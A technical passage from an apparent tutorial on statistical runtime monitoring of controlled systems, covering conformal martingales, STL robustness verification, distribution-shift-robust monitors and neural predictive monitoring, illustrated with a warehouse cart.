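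If that share is about 1/4,000, the gambler must multiply it by 80,000 instead of 20, which takes 15 steps at a multiplier of 2.24. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the fault, and that no method with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid this growth. In their experiments, the new method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations.

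Kuang and Xia's multiplier divides the gambler's chosen probability for an interval by its exact probability, so they don't need a band. The false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$, averaged over the draw of the reference set. If the gambler gives a 50% chance to an error above all 19 reference errors and two such errors follow, the multipliers are 10 and 5.25, and the wealth passes 20 on the second step. If the first error isn't above all 19, the gambler loses nearly half the money, so Kuang and Xia use an algorithm that learns how much to bet. Their test reached 80% detection earlier than the conditional martingale in all the synthetic settings from Shaer and colleagues' paper.

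More data in operation can't fully make up for a small calibration set. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed number of calibration errors limits the power of any test whose false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ for every distribution. Suppose the density of errors under normal conditions is nowhere more than $c$ times the density under faulty ones. Then any set of $n$ calibration errors is at most $c^n$ times as likely under normal conditions as under faulty ones. If the calibration errors had also come from faulty conditions, they would have the same distribution as the errors in operation, so any alarm would be false and would have probability at most $\alpha$. The test's chance of detecting the fault is therefore at most $c^n\alpha$, however much data is collected in operation.

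Suppose the cart's normal errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 m/s, and wear extends the range to 0.21 m/s. Then $c=1.05$. With 19 calibration errors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of ever detecting the wear is at most 12.6%.

### Alarms without model mismatch

A martingale detects any departure from exchangeability in the scores, whether or not the departure is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier built for data in which 25% of examples belong to one class. The martingales behaved similarly when that share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which barely affected accuracy, and when it rose from 50% to 85%, which reduced accuracy substantially.

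They propose testing for an increase in average loss instead. Their monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current loss exceeds an upper bound on the original loss plus a tolerance. If the loss counts the cart's misses, a monitor with a tolerance of five percentage points would ignore a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12%. But the loss has to reflect what matters, because a test for larger errors would not detect the heavier load.

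Testing the loss directly is also slower than using martingales. Prinster and colleagues compared the two on three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. With a 1% false-alarm rate and no tolerance, martingales detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, and the loss test after 537, 603 and 803.

Errors along a control run are also correlated, so the null hypothesis can fail even if the model hasn't become worse. The earlier cart drives fast on 10% of its steps and has its largest errors there, and two of its 19 calibration errors come from fast steps. During a fast stretch, every p-value is at most 0.15, and the power bet raises the wealth from 1 to 20 in about six steps. Six fast steps in a row would have a probability of one in a million if the steps were independent, but a real cart takes them whenever it crosses the warehouse.

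Computing one p-value per run, from the run's largest error, avoids these false alarms. But it delays detection, because the power martingale would need four faulty runs in a row to reach 20. P-values that share one set of calibration runs are also still dependent.

### Allowing for an expected shift

A new planner can also trigger an alarm. If it drives fast on 40% of steps, the wealth from the power bet with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a large calibration set would reach 20 after about 16 steps on average, even if the steps were independent. The weighted martingales of Prinster and colleagues correct the p-values for this shift, using the same likelihood ratios that weighted conformal prediction uses for thresholds. The weighted p-values are uniform again, so the martingale is not expected to grow. The wet floor from the earlier comparison leaves the weights equal, so the wealth still reaches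 20 in about 16 steps.

WATCH runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, which for the cart are its states and actions. The other monitors the prediction errors, using weights that a classifier starts estimating when the input martingale's wealth crosses a set level. If only the input martingale has grown, WATCH treats the shift as harmless. If only the error martingale raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If the error martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale has also grown, WATCH concludes that the input shift is too severe to correct.

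On medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a shift that left coverage above its 90% target. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted one didn't, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On images with increasing brightness, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest corruption, while the weighted one did so only at the most severe.

The diagnosis is less reliable for a controlled system. If a wet floor makes the cart slide and spend more time at high speed, both martingales may grow, and WATCH would then attribute the fault to the inputs.

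Prinster and colleagues issued a correction adding a condition to their theorem, that a new observation may depend on the set of earlier values but not on their order. Consecutive steps of a cart violate this condition because its next velocity depends on its latest one. WATCH also fixes the calibration set once it starts adapting, which makes later p-values dependent in the way Kuang and Xia describe.

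### Plain transition error on PushT

The power of any of these tests depends on the score. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared five scores on recordings of PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. The recorded state was only the pusher's position in the plane, and the action was the position it should move to. Five separately trained neural networks predicted the next position.

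Each example was a window of 32 steps (3.2 seconds). Or compared 700 normal windows with 5,250 in which he had altered either the positions or the actions, for example by delaying the positions or reversing a segment of the actions. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random altered window scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half.

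| Score of a window | AUC |
|---|---|
| Largest one-step error of the networks' average prediction | 0.982 |
| The same error, divided by the networks' disagreement | 0.972 |
| Maximum of the scaled error and measures of abrupt changes in positions and actions | 0.957 |
| Largest disagreement among the networks | 0.828 |
| Abrupt changes in positions alone | 0.592 |

Plain transition error best separated altered windows from normal ones. Taking the maximum of several measures can do worse than using the best one alone, because an extra measure may raise a normal window's score above an altered one's. An engineer can still record the other measures for diagnosis without using them to trigger the alarm.

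The test favours transition error because Or altered either positions or actions, but not both, which creates the kind of disagreement that an action-conditioned prediction error measures. Friction and the block's weight stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't show how well any score detects a real change in dynamics. It also used one training run and one split of the data.

Or sets the alarm threshold at the 571st smallest of 600 calibration scores from normal windows, the conformal rank for a 5% false-alarm rate. Some of the windows come from the same episodes, so they aren't 600 exchangeable runs, and Or doesn't report how often normal test windows exceed the threshold.

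## Predicting violations of temporal-logic requirements

An alarm that the model has stopped matching reality doesn't show whether the cart is about to hit anything. The alarm may sound when a cart is on a wet floor in an empty aisle and in no danger, and a cart with a perfect model can still drive towards a person. Predictive runtime verification addresses this problem by forecasting the rest of a run and checking the forecast against a written requirement. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, explain that tests before deployment aren't enough because a system that meets its requirement on 99% of runs still fails on the other 1%, and an operator would like to recognise such a run while it is happening.

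### Requirements as numbers

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Its smallest parts are predicates, which are conditions of the form $h(x)\ge 0$ on the state $x$ at one moment. For "at least 1 m from the nearest person", $h$ is the distance $d$ minus 1. STL combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that apply over a time interval. "Stay at least 1 m away for the next three steps" becomes

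$$\phi = G_{[1,3]}(d\ge 1),$$

where $G$ means "always". The operator $F$ means "eventually", and $U$ means "until".

Conformal prediction uses a numerical score, but a requirement is either satisfied or violated. The robustness $\rho$ measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a requirement. The following rules define it, starting from the predicates.

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
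| $h(x)\ge 0$ | $h(x)$ |
| not $\phi$ | minus the robustness of $\phi$ |
| $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ | the smaller of the two |
| $\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$ | the larger of the two |
| always $\phi$ | the smallest value over the interval |
| eventually $\phi$ | the largest value over the interval |
| $\phi_1$ until $\phi_2$ | the best moment for $\phi_2$ to become true, scored by the smaller of $\phi_2$ then and $\phi_1$ at its worst before then |

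Suppose the model predicts distances of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5 m over the next three steps. The predicate values are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 m, so the robustness is 0.5 m. A signal satisfies the requirement if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

This number measures a margin in space. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) also describes time robustness, which measures how far time can shift before the verdict changes.

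When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two margins, even if the margins have different units. If the cart must stay at least 1 m away and below 0.5 m/s, margins of 0.3 m and 0.05 m/s give a robustness of 0.05. Dividing each predicate by a typical error in its quantity puts the margins on a common scale, as it did for nonconformity scores, and does not change whether the requirement is satisfied.

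### Calibrating the predicted robustness

Lindemann and colleagues propose two algorithms. Both use a predictor that forecasts future states from the states observed so far, and both need independent runs of the same system for calibration. The direct method calibrates the robustness itself:

1. For each calibration run, forecast the states after a fixed time $t$ and compute the robustness of the observed part followed by the forecast.
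2. Compute the robustness of the run as it really went.
3. Use the predicted robustness minus the true robustness as the nonconformity score. It is positive when the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Take the conformal threshold $C$ of these scores.
5. In a new run, subtract $C$ from the predicted robustness. If the result is positive, certify that the run will meet the requirement.

In the example, subtracting the threshold of 0.3 m from the robustness of 0.5 m gives a lower bound of $+0.2$ m, so the method certifies the next three steps as safe.

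The lower bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on average over all runs, including those the monitor does not certify. The failure rate among certified runs can therefore exceed $\alpha$, as with the tightened plans of Natraj and colleagues. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the monitor certifies half of all runs, up to 10% of the certified runs can fail. Lindemann and colleagues state their theorem as a guarantee that applies whenever the predicted robustness exceeds $C$, but they also note that the probability is marginal, and their proof establishes only the average guarantee.

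The threshold also applies to a single time $t$, so a cart that checks its forecast ten times a second needs a threshold for each check. As with repeated alarm tests, the 5% doesn't limit the chance of at least one error during the run.

A run that fails certification may still satisfy $\phi$, because the lower bound can be negative while the true robustness is positive. To predict a violation with confidence, an engineer can apply the same method to "not $\phi$", which gives an upper bound on the true robustness. If the predicted robustness is $-0.5$ m and the threshold for pessimistic errors is 0.3 m, the true robustness is at most $-0.2$ m with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A monitor with both bounds classifies each run as safe, unsafe or undecided.

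### Calibrating the predicted states

The indirect method calibrates the state forecasts and works out what they imply for the requirement:

1. Use the union bound to calibrate a radius around the forecast state for each of the $H$ future steps.
2. For every predicate and step, find the worst value of $h$ inside the region.
3. Combine these worst values with the usual robustness rules. If the result is positive, certify the run.

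Suppose the radii are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m. A position error can reduce the distance to a person by at most its own size, so the worst-case distances are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 m. The worst-case robustness is $-0.1$ m, so the method does not certify the run. It does show that the third step is at risk, so a planner can change that part of its plan. The direct method gives only one number for the whole run.

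The last step works because a minimum or maximum never decreases when its inputs increase. If every predicate is at least as large as its worst value, the robustness of the whole formula is at least as large as the robustness computed from those worst values. Negation reverses this, so the method first rewrites the formula without "not", which is always possible. When a predicate's worst value is hard to compute, the lower bound $h(\hat x)-L_hC$ can replace it, where $\hat x$ is the forecast state, $C$ is the radius and $L_h$ is the predicate's Lipschitz constant.

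The direct method is usually less conservative. It doesn't split the miss rate across steps, so three steps at a 10% miss rate need nine calibration runs instead of 29. It also leaves out errors that don't affect the outcome. Only the closest approach to a person counts, and the error in that minimum distance is often smaller than the largest error in the distances at each step, and never larger.

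But the direct threshold is the same for every situation, while the indirect radii grow with the horizon. Suppose the predicted distances are 1.25, 2.0 and 2.5 m, with the closest approach first. The direct method subtracts its 0.3 m threshold from the predicted robustness of 0.25 m, which gives $0.25-0.3=-0.05$ m, so it does not certify the run. The indirect method gives worst-case distances of 1.05, 1.6 and 1.9 m and a robustness of $+0.05$ m, so it certifies the run.

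Nested formulas make the indirect method more conservative because it computes the worst value of each predicate separately. Suppose a robot must keep out of a corner where both $x$ and $y$ exceed 1 m. The forecast is (0.90, 0.95) and the radius is 0.11 m. Either coordinate could exceed 1 m by itself, so the worst values of the predicates $x \le 1$ and $y \le 1$ are both negative, and the method doesn't certify the position. But reaching the corner takes an error of at least $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.112$ m, so no point within the radius violates the requirement. The direct method avoids this problem because it computes robustness only for forecasts and real runs.

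The indirect method has the advantage when the requirement changes. Neither method needs a new predictor, but the direct method needs a new threshold for every formula, while the indirect radii stay valid for any formula over the same forecast steps. The radii also cover all such formulas at once, because every lower bound holds whenever the true states stay inside the prediction regions. An engineer who checks ten requirements with the direct method has to divide the miss rate among them to get the same assurance.

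### An aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated F-16 fighter jet that recovers from a dive. They drew the initial speed, altitude, angles and turn rates at random. A recurrent neural network, trained on 1,520 runs, forecast the altitude from past altitudes alone. The jet had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds, and the target miss rate was 5%.

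The direct bound held on 96 of 100 test runs, and no run certified by either method violated the requirement. The indirect bounds were lower because that method splits the 5% failure probability over 200 steps. This split requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, and even with the 5,680 available, each radius was the largest calibration error at that step.

The second test used two neural-network controllers that steer a car through a long left turn in the CARLA driving simulator. One had learned by imitation, the other was a control barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. Noise disturbed the steering, and the starting position varied. One requirement was that, after the first ten seconds, the car stay within 2.25 m of the centre of its lane. The other was a nested formula about recovery:

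$$G_{[10,\infty)}\big(|c|\ge 1.25 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,5]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,(|c|\le 1.25)\big),$$

where $c$ is the distance from the centre. Whenever the car drifts 1.25 m or more from the centre, it must begin a five-second stretch within 1.25 m of it no more than five seconds later.

For each controller, Lindemann and colleagues trained the predictor on 700 runs and used 200 more for calibration. With 200 calibration runs and a 5% miss rate, the indirect method could forecast at most ten steps, so they used only the direct method. The table shows the direct method's results on 100 test runs per row.

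| System | Requirement | Runs where the bound held | Certified runs that violated the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Car, imitation | Stay in lane | 95 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function | Stay in lane | 95 | 0 |
| Car, imitation | Recover | 98 | 1 |
| Car, barrier function | Recover | 92 | 2 |

The results are consistent with the 95% target, since even with exactly 95% coverage, 92 or fewer successes in 100 would occur about 13% of the time. A monitor that certified nothing would score zero in every row of the last column, so that column is weaker evidence than it seems. Lindemann and colleagues plot the predicted and true robustness but don't count the certified runs, so the results don't show how often the monitor gives a useful answer.

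### Learning the robustness directly

In a third approach, Cairoli and colleagues train a neural network to imitate a slow but exact checker, without forecasting states. The checker labels example states with the verdict or robustness of the runs that start there, and the trained network approximates these labels fast enough to use at runtime.

In a random system, the same state can lead to many futures, so a single predicted robustness isn't enough. In a separate paper on quantitative predictive monitoring, the same three researchers use conformalised quantile regression. A network learns to predict a low quantile of the robustness for each state, such as the value that only 10% of futures fall below. The score for each calibration run is the predicted quantile minus the true robustness, and the monitor corrects new predictions by subtracting a threshold set from these scores.

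Suppose the network predicts a low quantile of $+0.15$ m in a quiet aisle and $-0.10$ m at a busy crossing, and the threshold is 0.05 m. Subtracting the threshold gives lower bounds of $+0.10$ m and $-0.15$ m, so the monitor certifies only the aisle. The margin adapts to the place because the network has learned that outcomes vary more at the crossing. The direct method can do something similar if the engineer divides its score by a predicted error size, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

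The quantile method needs new labels and a new network for each new requirement. Lindemann and colleagues say the main advantage of their own approach is that it avoids this. They also note that the quantile method assumes a Markovian system, one whose future depends only on its current state. Cairoli and colleagues regard this as a mild restriction because adding variables to the state can usually make the assumption true. For the cart, the state would have to include the wetness of the floor, which the cart doesn't measure.

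| | Direct | Indirect | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity calibrated | Predicted robustness | Forecast state at each step | Predicted quantile of robustness |
| Fewest calibration runs for three steps at 10% | 9 | 29 | 9 |
| Work for a new requirement | New threshold | None, if the horizon is the same | New network and threshold |
| Shows which step or predicate is at risk | No | Yes | No |

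### One monitor for many requirements

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to change the requirements of a monitor that has only camera images. The requirements are written in past-time STL, whose formulas refer to the last steps and not to future ones, so the monitor estimates whether the system has met its requirement so far instead of forecasting violations. This estimate is uncertain because images don't show distances and speeds directly.

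The engineer chooses basic formulas, called atoms. For the cart, they might include "at least 1 m from everyone throughout the last ten steps" and "below 0.2 m/s at some point in the last ten steps". A neural network predicts the robustness of every atom from the images. The monitor can then evaluate any combination of atoms with "and" and "or", without further training or calibration, by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". If the lower bounds for the two atoms are $+0.2$ and $-0.1$, the bound is $-0.1$ for "both" and $+0.2$ for "either".

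One calibration covers every combination of atoms for the same reason that the indirect method works. If no atom's prediction is too high by more than its margin, any combination of minimums and maximums of the lower bounds is at most the same combination of the true values. Hoxha and colleagues also prove that the list of atom values is the smallest representation that supports all these formulas. Each atom is itself one of the formulas, so the monitor must be able to recover its value from any adequate representation.

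Predicting every predicate at every past step requires 102 numbers for two predicates and a 50-step history. Predicting atoms that apply "always" or "eventually" to each predicate over three intervals requires only 12. However, the engineer must choose the atoms in advance, and a formula that can't be built from them needs a new network.

Hoxha and colleagues also built a rolling monitor, which predicts only the current value of each predicate and keeps its past predictions. The network has less to learn, but an "always" formula over 50 steps depends on about 50 estimates, and the margin has to allow for the worst of them. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the rolling monitor had tighter bounds over short histories, while the atom-based monitor's bounds were up to four times tighter over long ones. Both met their coverage target on recorded driving data from the self-driving car company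 Waymo.

Their guarantees also account for repeated checks. One version holds at every moment of an episode simultaneously, and the other holds at a randomly chosen moment.

### When the deployed system differs from the simulator

Engineers often calibrate a monitor on runs from a simulator that differs somewhat from the real system. To account for this, the robust monitors of Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the enlarged threshold for a bounded shift, assuming that the divergence between simulated and real runs is at most $\epsilon$. The same limit applies to the scores, because computing a score from a run can't increase the divergence. The direct method needs no change other than the larger threshold.

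The indirect method can handle only a very small distribution shift because it splits the miss rate across time steps. Splitting a 20% miss rate over 13 steps gives finite thresholds only if the shift $\epsilon$, measured in total variation distance, is below 0.015. Zhao and colleagues instead use one score per run, the largest scaled error, which raises the limit to 0.2. In a second variant, the score is the largest scaled error over all predicates and steps, which avoids searching each region for its worst point. The threshold in this variant depends on the predicates but not on how the formula combines them, so it can be reused for a new formula with the same predicates and horizon.

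Zhao and colleagues tested the monitors on a simulated robot arm that had to bring a box close to a human inspector, keep it below a speed limit while there, and put it down near a target. In deployment, the box started 1 cm further away along each of two axes. About 10% of the starting positions then lie outside the original range, so the total variation distance between the original and deployment runs is about 0.1. They estimated a smaller distance between the scores, 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect ones.

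All the indirect variants exceeded the 80% coverage target. In a simpler test, the random noise in an aircraft's altitude was about 17% larger in deployment. The direct method reached 80% coverage only with the robust threshold, while the indirect variants reached it without that threshold because they were already conservative.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to groups of robots. Its logic adds operators for distance within a network, so a requirement can be that a drone always stays within six seconds' communication time of another drone flying below 50 m. Robustness still consists of minima and maxima, now over agents as well as times, so the calibration is the same.

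The drones flew through a field of obstacles at a reference speed of 6 in simulation and 5.9 in deployment, less than 2% slower. In one comparison, three neural networks forecast the flight of five drones from step 50 to step 120. The coverage target was 70%, and the assumed shift was $\epsilon=0.217$. With 500 calibration runs, the robust threshold is the 460th smallest score, which covers about 92% of the simulated runs.

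| Predictor | Direct method, coverage after the shift | Indirect variants, coverage after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 78% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 69% | 100% |
| Transformer | 87% | 100% |

The 69% is within chance variation for 100 test runs. The robust threshold was necessary because a change of less than 2% in speed reduced the convolutional network's coverage from about 92% to 69%. The indirect variants are conservative, as their 100% coverage shows. The transformer had the largest forecast errors and the lowest bounds on robustness, so its high coverage doesn't make it the best predictor.

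These experiments test the theorem under favourable conditions, because the researchers estimated $\epsilon$ from deployment runs. An engineer with hundreds of such runs could calibrate on them and wouldn't need a robust threshold. Zhao and colleagues say that in practice $\epsilon$ is a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control.

They also measured computing time for five drones, not counting the time spent on forecasts. The direct method took 23 seconds to calibrate on 500 runs and 0.05 seconds to check a new run. The indirect variant that searches each region took 0.1 seconds to calibrate but 3.1 seconds to check a run, which is too slow for a cart that decides ten times a second. The predicate-based variant took 11 seconds to calibrate and 0.09 seconds to check a run, so it can identify the predicate at risk in only 0.04 seconds more than the direct method takes to compute its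 single number.

### A predicted violation and a wrong model

A predicted violation describes the system's future under the model, not whether the model is right. If the model forecasts distances of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 m and the cart then comes that close, the cart violates the requirement, but the model was accurate and the fault is in the plan.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the model, trained on dry concrete, forecasts distances of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5 m, and the direct method certifies the run as safe because its lower bound on robustness is $+0.2$ m. On a wet floor the real distances are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.9 m. The true robustness is $-0.1$ m, so the score is 0.6, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3. This is evidence of model mismatch, but the monitor can compute the score only after the cart has come too close.

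A score based on robustness can also miss a mismatch entirely. If the real distances are 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5 m, the first forecast is wrong by 0.6 m, three times the radius for that step. But the true robustness is 0.4 m and the score is only 0.1, well within the threshold. The direct method correctly reports that the requirement holds, but its scores don't show that the model has failed. The state errors used by the indirect method do. They also show errors that make the run safer than forecast, which the direct method scores as negative.

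A lower bound can be negative because of forecast uncertainty alone. In the three-step example, the model predicted no violation, and every forecast distance was at least 1.5 m. The indirect bound was still $-0.1$ m because the third-step forecast was too uncertain to rule out a violation. Better predictions or more calibration data could remove that doubt without changing the plan, whereas a forecast of 0.7 m calls for a different plan. A monitor should therefore record the predicted robustness and the lower bound separately.

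The difference matters even more once a shield brakes the cart in response to the bound. Braking hides whether the violation would have happened, so the run can't serve as a calibration example for the controller without the shield. Using only the runs that the shield never interrupts would bias the sample toward those that looked safe. Calibration therefore needs runs in which the monitor records its verdict without the shield braking the cart. If the requirement involves people, these runs have to take place in a simulator or on a test track with dummies.

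## Neural monitors of reachability that reject uncertain predictions

The monitors in the previous section forecast how a run will continue. A related task is to decide whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a given time. Engineers often ask this about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. Suppose the cart cruises at constant speed until it is 0.6 m from the loading dock, then switches to braking. On dry concrete it needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, and the distance grows with the square of the speed, so it stops in time from any speed below about 1.1 m/s. The monitor must decide from the current mode, distance and speed whether the cart can hit the dock within two seconds.

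For this cart, a formula gives the answer. For most hybrid systems, an engineer needs a model checker, a program that analyses every possible run of a mathematical model. No such program can settle the question for all hybrid systems. Many tools compute a set larger than the set of reachable states, so they can't give a definite answer when that set touches the unsafe region. The tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues treats these unknown cases as unsafe. The computation is also usually too slow to repeat at every control step.

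### Training on a model checker's answers

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, train a neural network in advance to imitate the slow program, as Cairoli and colleagues do for robustness values. They sample states from a chosen distribution and label each one "unsafe" if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within the time limit, and "safe" otherwise. A simulator provides the labels when each state has only one possible future, and a model checker provides them when there are several. For most of their test systems, they labelled 20,000 states, using about 70% to train the network and the rest for calibration. The network outputs a likelihood for each label, and the two add up to 1.

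The nonconformity score of a state and a label is 1 minus the label's likelihood. For a new state, the method computes a p-value for each label by comparing its score to the scores of the calibration states with their true labels. The prediction region contains every label whose p-value is above the target miss rate.

Suppose the cart's network has scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.15, then 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, on 19 calibration states. The network misclassified the states that scored 0.60 and 0.80. The cart is now cruising 0.8 m from the dock, and the table shows the results for two speeds.

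| Speed | Likelihood of "safe" | p-value of "safe" | p-value of "unsafe" | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 1.08 m/s | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 90% | 20% |

At 1.00 m/s, "safe" has a score of 0.03. Seventeen calibration scores are at least that large, so the label's p-value is 18/20. At a 5% miss rate, the region contains only "safe". At 1.08 m/s, the region contains both labels at a 5% miss rate, so the prediction is uncertain. It contains only "safe" at 10% and is empty at 20%.

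Confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, and credibility is the largest p-value. With two labels, confidence is high when the label the network did not predict fits the calibration data badly, and credibility is high when the label it predicted fits well. The prediction region contains exactly one label for any miss rate from 1 minus the confidence up to, but not including, the credibility. For the faster cart, this range is 10% up to 20%.

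*Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) informally describes confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct. The guarantee does not support this interpretation, because it holds on average over states and for a miss rate chosen in advance. For the faster cart, the confidence is 90%, although the network's likelihood for "safe" is only 65%.

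### Rare unsafe states

The guarantee also averages over both labels. If only 4% of states are unsafe, a region with 95% coverage could leave out the correct label for every unsafe state. In this case, Cairoli and colleagues recommend label-conditional p-values, which compare the score for "unsafe" only with calibration states that are truly unsafe, and the score for "safe" only with those that are truly safe. The miss rate then holds for each label separately, as it does for floor regions with their own thresholds. At a 5% miss rate, this requires at least 19 unsafe calibration states.

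### Learning which predictions to reject

The standard 95% region is of little use for a network that is right more than 99% of the time. The label the network didn't choose always has a score above 0.5, and fewer than 1% of calibration scores are that high, so that label's p-value is below 5%. The region therefore contains either the label the network chose or nothing, and about 5% of regions are empty.

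Bortolussi and colleagues instead use confidence and credibility to detect likely errors. They compute both for each calibration state, leaving out that state's own score, and record whether the network misclassified it. A linear support vector classifier, which finds a boundary between two groups of points, then learns a threshold for each measure. The method learns separate thresholds for missed dangers and false alarms and keeps the stricter ones. It rejects a prediction if its confidence or credibility is below the threshold for that measure.

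Errors are so rare that a rule would look very accurate even if it never rejected anything. Training therefore penalises a missed error more heavily than a needless rejection. If 10 of 6,000 calibration states are missed dangers, overlooking one is penalised as heavily as about 600 needless rejections. Engineers can change this ratio with a single parameter.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated systems, using 10,000 test states per system. The table shows averages over five runs, before and after a round of active learning, which retrains the network on states where its predictions were uncertain.

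| System (number of variables) | Errors caught, before | Predictions rejected, before | Errors caught, after | Predictions rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron (2) | 41.6 of 41.8 | 5.7% | 8.2 of 8.2 | 1.2% |
| Artificial pancreas (9) | 51.0 of 51.2 | 6.2% | 10.6 of 10.8 | 1.0% |
| Helicopter (29) | 80.4 of 82.0 | 9.9% | 21.6 of 22.8 | 2.7% |
| Three water tanks (3) | 18.2 of 18.2 | 6.0% | 3.8 of 3.8 | 0.7% |
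| Cruise control (4) | 15.2 of 15.2 | 3.5% | 3.8 of 3.8 | 0.5% |

The network's accuracy was 99.2% to 99.8% before active learning and 99.8% to 99.96% after. Checking one prediction took 0.3 to 2 milliseconds, fast enough for a cart that makes ten decisions a second. The time depends on the size of the calibration set, not on the number of variables in the system.

Most rejections are unnecessary. For the neuron, the rule rejected about 568 predictions to catch 42 errors. Bortolussi and colleagues claim that their thresholds minimise the probability of wrongly accepting or rejecting a prediction. By that measure, rejecting nothing would have been better, with 42 wrong decisions instead of about 526. The rule is useful because missing a danger is much worse than rejecting a prediction needlessly. But it has no conformal guarantee, because the classifier learns the thresholds from a handful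 of errors. On the helicopter, the rule missed 1.2 errors after active learning. All of them were unsafe states that the network classified as safe, and they made up about a tenth of the network's errors of that kind.

With two labels, both p-values depend only on the likelihood of the chosen label, apart from random tie-breaking, so they add no information about which states are doubtful. Rejecting on confidence or credibility therefore means rejecting every prediction whose likelihood is below some cutoff. The 2021 paper reports that the difference between the two likelihoods detects errors poorly. That difference ranks states in the same order as the p-values, so any advantage of the conformal measures must come from how the cutoff is chosen. This is plausible because an accurate network's likelihoods cluster near 1, while the credibility values are more spread out.

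### Adding rejected states to the data

The active-learning loop has two phases.

1. Sample 100,000 states, label those that the current rule rejects, and add them temporarily to the calibration set. Learn a more precise rejection rule from the enlarged set.
2. Sample another 200,000 states and label those that the new rule rejects. Divide them between the training and calibration sets, then retrain the network and the rejection rule.

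The helicopter used 250,000 and 500,000 states instead. A round took about 10 minutes for the simplest systems and 2.25 hours for those that needed the model checker.

Adding the same number of randomly chosen states helped much less. Across the five systems, it reduced total errors from 208 to 161, while active learning reduced them to 49. The comparison somewhat favours active learning because it leaves out the labels from the first phase. For the water tanks, active learning added about 4,100 states, but the first phase had already labelled about 6,000 others.

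Active learning overrepresents difficult states compared with those the monitor will meet in operation, so the conformal guarantee is lost. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) acknowledge this loss in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, although the 2019 paper had argued that the guarantee survives because the new training and calibration states come from the same distribution.

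Coverage nevertheless rose after active learning in their experiments, as did the share of regions with exactly one label. They attribute this to better accuracy, but for a pair of coupled oscillators, one version's accuracy fell slightly, from 99.19% to 99.10%, while coverage rose from 95.7% to 98.0%. A likelier explanation is that the difficult states added large scores to the calibration set, which raised the p-values of ordinary states, so some regions that had been empty now contained the network's answer.

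### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Sampling several sets of weights gives several predictions for the same state, and their mean and variance measure the network's uncertainty. A second model then learns which combinations of mean and variance indicate an error.

In *Bayesian Neural Predictive Monitoring*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of estimating the distribution over a neural network's weights on six systems. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights, averaged 99.3% accuracy after active learning, detected 92% of errors and rejected 2.4% of predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the distribution itself, did worse on average and was less reliable. Before active learning, its accuracy on a pendulum balanced on a cart was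 87%, and it rejected a quarter of the predictions. Variational inference reached 99.6% accuracy on the same task and rejected 1.7%.

In the direct comparison of 2021, the conformal version did better than the Bayesian version on every measure and caught all errors on five of six systems. The Bayesian version needs careful tuning and can perform very badly without it. But the test states came from the same distribution as the training states, so the comparison doesn't show how either version handles unfamiliar states. The 2021 paper argues that the Bayesian measure remains meaningful where there are no data, while an ordinary network behaves almost randomly there.

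### Unfamiliar states and noisy sensors

The researchers describe credibility as a measure of how well the training data suit a particular state. Low credibility can indicate a state unlike the calibration data, but only if the network is unsure about it. A network can be confidently wrong far from its data. If the cart reaches 3 m/s, a speed absent from the training data, and the network gives "safe" a likelihood of 0.99, the prediction's credibility is 100%.

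Credibility can also be low for a familiar state near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, as for the cart at 1.08 m/s. If the cart spends more time close to this boundary, the monitor will reject more predictions, even though the model is correct.

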